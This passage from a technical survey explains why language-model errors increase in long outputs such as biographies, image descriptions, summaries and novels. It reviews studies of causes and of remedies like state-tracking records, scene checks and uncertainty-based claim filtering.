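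The study of five-part questions tests this more broadly, because the questions set the facts in advance and the model can't begin with the ones it knows best. Accuracy still fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth, or about 5 points per position. Nearly all the models also did better when they answered the same questions one at a time, so combining questions does seem to reduce accuracy. But o3-mini wrote the five questions from a Wikipedia article and might have begun with the most prominent fact. Comparing accuracy at each position with accuracy on the same questions asked singly would show how much of the decline comes from the order.

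Tu and colleagues tested for facts exhaustion by asking models to judge their own claims. They turned each claim into a question and answer, then asked the model whether the answer was right, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The Self-Known score is the share of supported claims the model accepts, and the Self-Unknown score is the share of unsupported claims it rejects. If a model runs out of reliable knowledge, it should become less certain of its true claims towards the end of the text.

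ChatGPT showed signs of this. When given the extra option, it no longer approved many true claims, more often those late in the text. For several of the stronger models, neither score changed much with position, although the number of unsupported claims rose further into the text. But these scores are a crude measure of knowledge, since even GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus averaged only around 50% on Self-Known.

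Tu and colleagues also derive a formula that connects the two scores with factual precision:

precision = (1 − Self-Unknown) / (2 − Self-Unknown − Self-Known).

The formula follows if a model accepts a share of its claims equal to the share that are true. For example, a model that accepts 90% of its true claims and rejects half of its false ones would have a precision of 0.5/0.6, or 83%. The formula closely matched the human-checked ChatGPT data, but it describes how well a model's confidence fits its accuracy and does not explain why accuracy falls.

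Giving models retrieved documents about the subject improved precision but didn't eliminate the decline in later sentences. This suggests that missing knowledge isn't the only cause, although a model can also run out of relevant material in the documents.

### Descriptions of images with less to describe

Experiments with photographs are a closer parallel to facts exhaustion because researchers can control exactly how much there is to describe. Models that describe images tend to invent objects late in the description. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length is responsible, using 500 photographs and three models, including LLaVA 1.5 7B.

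In one version, they cropped each photograph to a central square about a third of the original area. In another, they put two sentences describing the photograph in the prompt and asked for other details. In both cases, the invented objects appeared earlier in the response. The more of the image the prompt described, the earlier they appeared.

Where a model invents objects in its description depends on how much of the picture remains to be described. Zheng and colleagues conclude that context matters as well as length, because a model that has already mentioned the objects it recognises starts to add plausible ones. The inventions are also far from random. When each model answered five different prompts about the same photograph, only about 30% of the invented objects, on average, appeared in just one response. The scene repeatedly led the model to invent the rest.

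The positions are fractions of the response length, so they don't show whether cropping a photograph leads to more inventions in total. The result is still valuable because the researchers directly changed how many facts were available, which Zhao and colleagues could do only indirectly, by adding a topic.

### Summaries that become less faithful towards the end

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* reports that summaries become clearly less faithful to the source document toward the end, although they should be less prone to facts exhaustion because the model has the whole document in its input. The models summarised Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in at most 30% of the original length. A program split the summaries into atomic facts and scored how well the document supports each one, from 0 to 1. The table gives the average score for each fifth of the summary,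 for inputs of 8,000 tokens.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The last fifth of Llama's output scored 3 to 12 points below the average of the other four fifths at every input length tested. Mistral's last fifth was about 5 points lower at two of the eight input lengths and roughly level or slightly better at the other six. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also became less faithful towards the end. Llama's decline also appeared with scientific papers and government reports.

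These declines correspond to modest growth rates. If we treat 1 minus the score as the share of unfaithful facts and assume the facts are spread evenly, Llama's errors at 8,000 tokens of input are on average 54% of the way through the summary. The earlier formula for error positions then gives a length exponent of about 1.2. The same calculation gives about 1.07 for Mistral.

The scoring method may exaggerate the drop at the end. It compares each fact with one passage of the source at a time and keeps the best match, so a concluding sentence that combines several passages can score badly even if it is accurate. As a check, the researchers scored human summaries of news articles, and those scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end. But those summaries are mostly lists of highlights, without the concluding remarks that models often add.

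The paper proposes an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. As the summary grows, the model may give more weight to its own text and less to the source. Consistent with this, Llama gave the last sentence of its summary almost four times as much attention as the first or middle one, but Mistral gave all three about equal attention.

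This is only a correlation, and it rests mainly on a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways. A longer summary also gives the model more of its own text to attend to, and a concluding sentence naturally refers back to what came before. To test the explanation, researchers would have to shift attention back to the source, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the last fifth of the summary improves.

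The paper's attempts to reduce the problem provide some indirect evidence. All of them used 7,000-token articles. The last column is the average of the five scores in each row.

| Method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| BooookScore: summarise parts of the document separately, then merge | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
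| MInference: have the model attend to only part of the input | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| LongWriter: use a version of the model trained on long outputs | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| AdaCAD: give the source more influence on the choice of each token | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

BooookScore improved the last fifth most, from 0.64 to 0.75. AdaCAD was equally faithful on average but didn't improve the last fifth. AdaCAD strengthens the source's influence, so it should have helped most there if late errors came mainly from using the source too little. This result counts somewhat against the attention explanation.

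The gains from MInference and LongWriter are less certain. MInference narrowed the gap between the last fifth and the rest from 10.3 points to 7.0, and LongWriter narrowed it to 6.5. But in the paper's main experiment, Llama's gap at the same input length was 7.5 points without any of these methods, so differences of about three points may be due to chance or to the choice of articles.

Short answers based on documents also become less faithful when the prompt asks for more detail. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a model answered 50 questions under three instructions, which called for one short sentence, a normal answer, or a detailed answer with supporting facts. On questions from SQuAD v2, longer answers were clearly less faithful, with a correlation of −0.56 between length and faithfulness. The correlations were about −0.25 on two collections whose questions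 require several pieces of evidence, and neither was statistically significant. A single passage may run out of relevant material sooner, which would explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Which test isolates which cause

| Possible cause | Test that isolates it | Tasks with evidence for it | Tasks with little or no sign of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts exhaustion | Keep total length fixed and change how much there is to say | GPT-4o biographies (Zhao and colleagues); image descriptions (Zheng and colleagues) | None in these experiments |
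| Error propagation | Edit earlier items, with the prompt and position unchanged | DNA letters (Amit and colleagues) | Biographies with a falsified first sentence (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Commitment to a false fact when the model knows the true one | Insert the true fact or a different false one, and ask the question separately | None in these experiments | Questions about obscure facts (Sadi and colleagues) |
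| Length of the preceding text | Check the same section after longer and shorter passages on another topic | DNA letters, but without random assignment of length (Amit and colleagues) | Biographies with up to about 450 preceding words (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Having to supply several facts at once | Ask the same questions singly and together, in random order | Five-part questions, but without random order (*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*) | None in these experiments |
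| Attention moving from the source to the model's own text | Shift attention back to the source and leave the rest of the model unchanged | Summaries, as a correlation only (*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*) | Not yet tested directly |

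## Writing long texts with fewer errors

Average error counts give a rough idea of how long a text to request from a model and how much checking to plan for. If errors follow a Poisson distribution and texts average *m* reported errors, the probability that a text has none is exp(−*m*). Claude Sonnet 4.5's ConStory-Bench stories average 0.37 reported errors, so about 69% should have none. With an average of 6.4, fewer than 0.2% would.

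The rate of 6.4 reports per 10,000 words is for NSTAgent, Wan and Chen's state-tracking system, writing 10,000-word stories with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table applies this rate and Claude's pooled rate of 0.41 to other lengths, on the assumption that neither rate changes with length.

| Length in words | Expected reports at 0.41 per 10,000 words | Chance of none | Expected reports at 6.4 per 10,000 words | Chance of none |
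|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 81% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 66% | 6.4 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 64 | Practically zero |

Much of the gap between the two rates probably comes from the judges rather than the writers. NSTAgent's stories average 11,365 words and therefore about 7.3 reports, so a Poisson distribution gives a 0.07% chance that a story has none. But the stories vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. A negative binomial distribution with the observed variance gives about 0.6%, so flawless stories are rare under either assumption.

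A story with no reported errors may still contain some. Li and colleagues measured a recall of 55% and a precision of 88.4% on planted errors. If the same rates held for Claude's stories, each story would contain an average of 0.37 × 0.884 / 0.55, or about 0.59, real errors, and 55% of the stories would have none. The true share of error-free stories is probably lower, since natural errors can be harder to find than planted ones.

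For fiction, the choice of length therefore depends mainly on how much checking the user has time for. At 7.2 reports per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word novel would have about 72. If each takes five minutes to check and fix, the work takes six hours, in addition to reading the book. The case for asking for a shorter text is stronger for factual writing, because the share of wrong facts tends to rise with length.

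### Keeping a record of the story

NSTAgent needs no special training of the model. It writes a novel as follows:

1. **Plan.** The model writes a premise of about 300 words and an outline with a title, description and word count for each chapter. The software then freezes the outline.
2. **Look back.** For each chapter, the model receives the user's prompt, the outline and a record of the story so far, but none of the earlier prose. It can open up to three earlier chapters and run up to five searches, each of which returns the eight best-matching passages.
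3. **Write.** The model submits the whole chapter. If it is more than 20% too short or too long, the software reports the word count and asks for another draft.
4. **Correct.** The model can replace exact passages in this chapter or earlier ones, up to three times, to fix contradictions.
5. **Update the record.** The model enters what has changed and moves on to the next chapter.

The record has three parts. The first describes each character's current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition, and each new description replaces the old one. The second lists past events that may matter later and aren't already in the outline. The third lists promises to the reader, such as an unexplained clue, which the model removes once the story resolves them. For one novel of 110,700 words, the final record was about 18,500 words and covered 17 characters, 153 events and 6 open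 promises.

Separate entries protect details that a summary can lose through repeated rewriting. In one fantasy story, a magic stone sings when it meets a chosen hero in chapters 2 and 3. In the rolling summary, the singing gradually became humming and pulsing, and chapter 8 then included the false claim that the stone had not sung since an event before both scenes. NSTAgent's version of the story had an entry for each scene, and these entries stayed unchanged.

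This is the state-tracking method from the earlier comparison by length. Its error density rose from 6.39 at 10,000 words to 7.24 at 100,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 6.83 to 7.22 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Wan and Chen also tested the system with parts removed. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full system had an error density of 8.35. Removing the record raised it to 9.40, and removing the tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.79. Both increases are statistically significant, but their confidence intervals overlap too much to show which part matters more.

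Without the record, the model read and searched earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31, but still dropped more plot threads (0.84 per 10,000 words instead of 0.53). Removing the tools had a larger effect on geographical contradictions, which rose from 0.41 to 0.64. The model confused names about twice as often in both cases.

A record can also preserve a mistake. In the horror story where Bishop Armitage becomes Bishop Haldane, the model entered the new name in the record and kept using it. A search would have revealed the problem, but GPT-5.6 Luna almost never searches. Neither model corrected earlier text more than about twice per story on average. Wan and Chen suggest adding a step to NSTAgent that compares new entries with the original chapters.

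A 100,000-word novel cost about $1.32 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at off-peak prices. The provider charged about a thirtieth of the normal price for input it had already processed, and without that discount the novel would have cost $2.28. A 10,000-word story cost 17 cents and had 6.39 reported contradictions per 10,000 words, while a story written in a single response cost 2 cents and had 9.29. The extra 15 cents is worth paying if a person is going to check the story anyway.

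### When extra machinery makes things worse

DOME, the outline-and-database system described earlier, also keeps a record, but its stories had more contradictions than those written in one pass. In 10,000-word stories, it had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against 9.3 for one pass, and 11.4 against 8.0 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Its thousands of calls to the model also made it expensive, at 76 cents per story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

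DOME splits the story into small facts that link two things, such as a person and a place, and retrieves those that match the people and things in the next chapter. The model can't choose what to look up. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME's stories had over three times as many name confusions as stories written in a single response, although a database should help with names. They also had far more style shifts and abandoned plot threads, but fewer contradictions about quantities (1.02 per 10,000 words instead of 1.56).

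The size of the gap is uncertain because Wan and Chen tested DOME on only 20 prompts, using their own adaptation of its code. In *ConWriter*, Li and colleagues found that DOME had a higher density than direct writing in four of nine combinations of model and length, and a lower density in the other five. They suggest that plans and memory help models that struggle on their own, but can interfere with stronger models unless the system also checks that each scene fits the story.

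### Checking each scene before writing the next

ConWriter, the system in that paper, does perform this check. It keeps fixed commitments, such as the characters' traits and the rules of the world, separate from a changing record of events, relationships and unresolved plotlines. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what must not happen. In a river crossing, for example, the traveller must start on the near bank, end on the far one, and not ride a horse that has already died.

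The model then drafts the scene, and the system checks it against these conditions and the record. If the system finds a violation, the model rewrites the sentences involved and the system checks again. It rejects a scene that still fails after a limited number of attempts, and only accepted scenes can change the record. This should prevent some errors from spreading, but only if the system notices them.

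ConWriter reduced error density by 51% to 87% wherever direct writing had any reported errors, but these percentages are based on few errors. At 12,000 words, the published densities imply about 26 errors in 60 stories by three models without ConWriter, and about 14 with it. ConWriter's stories were also 24% longer on average, which lowers the density further. The reduction is probably real, but these data don't establish its size.

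The categories ConWriter checks are also nearly the same as the judge's, so the system may be particularly good at removing the errors this judge checks for. Another judge might measure a smaller improvement.

The tests of ConWriter's parts are harder to interpret. When stories had to be at least 3,000 words long, removing the changing record raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error density from 0.13 to 0.75, and removing the checks raised it to 0.68. But the stories also differed in length, averaging 3,643 words with the full system, 6,738 without the record and 7,724 without the checks. In addition, the full system's density corresponds to a single reported error in 20 stories.

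ConWriter used 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct writing, depending on the model. It was also unreliable with GPT-5 at 6,000 and 12,000 words. After repeated requests for corrections, GPT-5 sometimes left the errors, or fixed them but missed the required length. Someone using such a system should limit the number of repair attempts and pass unresolved scenes to a person.

### Uncertainty as a warning signal

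Checking every passage takes time, so it would help to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. One possible signal is token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is zero if the model gives one token all the probability, and 1 bit if it splits the probability equally between two. For ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues measured entropy in stories by two Qwen3 models. Passages with errors averaged 1.28 bits for both models, which is 12% higher than the average for the larger model's whole texts (1.14) and 19% higher than for the smaller one's (1.07).

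This difference is small for picking out individual passages. For the larger model, it is like choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens instead of 2.2. If the entropy of single passages were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, a passage with an error would have higher entropy than a correct one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the difference may also come from names and numbers, which are hard to predict even when the model gets them right.

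Applying the same comparison to confidence gives a standard measure called AUROC, the probability that a correct item receives higher confidence than a wrong one. Amit and colleagues found that on SALT, their benchmark of exact tasks, many models scored only 0.45 to 0.7 when items were compared within the same answer. Confidence distinguished correct from wrong more reliably for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix. Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but lowered AUROC by about 23%. These scores may not apply to prose.

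Even a weak confidence signal can help someone who has time to check only part of a text. Suppose confidence is normally distributed among both correct and wrong passages, with an AUROC of 0.65. Checking the least certain 20% of passages would find about 38% of the errors, compared with 20% if they were chosen at random. With an AUROC of 0.8, it would find about 64%. Flags are therefore useful for deciding which passages to check first, but unflagged passages can still contain errors and shouldn't be trusted just because they weren't flagged.

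ConWriter checks a scene more closely when its uncertainty score is high, but doesn't count a high score as an error. To check for a contradiction, the reviewer also has to find the earlier passage, so a flag is most useful together with a search for the names, dates and objects involved.

### Removing doubtful claims from factual texts

Uncertainty is more useful for factual claims, which a program can check or remove one at a time. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question ten more times and measured how consistently the new answers supported each claim in the original. For biographies, the best scores had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80, depending on the model. Most of the benefit came from the first five extra answers.

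Scoring whole sentences worked less well, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72. In the SALT result, by contrast, larger units were easier to rank. A likely reason is that a sentence in a biography often mixes true and false claims. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of individual claims were correct, but only 46% of sentences were.

Removing the less certain half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Of every 100 claims, the method would remove about 23 of the 28 false ones, along with 27 of the 72 true ones. It therefore suits readers who need a short, reliable account better than those who need full coverage. The method also can't catch a false claim that the model repeats every time.

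An alternative to removing claims is to ask for a shorter text. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's 100-word biographies contained about 65% fewer wrong facts than its 200-word ones, assuming both had the same number of facts per word. Removing half of the claims in Gemini's biographies cut the false ones by about 82%. The comparison is rough because the models and checkers differ, but it suggests that asking for a shorter text gives much of the same benefit with almost no extra work.

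A system can make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a draft that states where and in which year an agreement was signed, when the evidence supports only the place. The paper's system splits an answer into claims and writes a vaguer version of each. It keeps the original claim if the support score is high enough, uses the vaguer version if only that version scores high enough, and omits the claim if neither does. The score thresholds come from a separate set of examples.

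They tested this on GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 questions, which contained 11,705 claims.

| Method | Claims kept | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11,705 | 92.3% |
| Accept or reject each whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% |
| Delete weakly supported claims | 10,823 | 98.8% |
| Make claims less specific or delete them | 11,085 | 98.7% |

Deletion removed about 768 unsupported claims and only 114 supported ones, so most of the gain comes from checking claims individually. Allowing claims to be made vaguer instead of deleted kept another 262, with nearly the same accuracy. But the answers averaged only about five claims, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on long reports.

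A model can also learn to do this selection. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to list its claims with a confidence for each, so that software can remove uncertain ones before the model writes the final answer. On biographies, accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 45.7% for the original model and 47.1% for an earlier reinforcement-learning method. The largest gain, from 49.2% to 64.7%, came from a training stage that corrected the stated confidence but left the claims in the training examples unchanged. This suggests the model got better at choosing which claims to make rather than learning more facts. About a third of the claims were still wrong, so these biographies would need checking against sources.

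Retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt, can supply facts the model doesn't know. As described earlier, it improved accuracy, but accuracy still declined in later sentences. Claim-by-claim checks may therefore be most useful near the end of a long factual text, though these three studies didn't test this because they compared methods rather than text lengths.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

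The best remedy depends on why the model made the error. A practical way to find the cause is to have a judge read a few drafts, check its reports by hand, and then look at what information the model had when it wrote each wrong passage.

- **The correct detail was in an earlier chapter that the model couldn't see.** Add a structured record and let the model search the earlier text.
- **The record itself was wrong.** Compare each new entry with the chapter it describes and with older entries, and correct it before the next chapter.
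- **The correct detail was already in the prompt.** More memory is unlikely to help. Check each scene as it is written, and limit the number of automatic repairs.
- **The model ran out of reliable facts.** Ask for a shorter text, supply sources, or remove claims that fail a check.
- **A summary drifted away from its source towards the end.** Summarise the document in parts and merge the results.
- **Later statements build on an earlier mistake.** Correct the mistake and rewrite everything that depends on it, because changing only the first sentence may create a new contradiction.

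It is worth testing any remedy before relying on it, using the same prompts and the same judge for each method compared. The variation in Wan and Chen's results suggests that with 20 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two methods would be about ±2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A test of that size could detect a failure as large as DOME's but could easily miss a smaller improvement.
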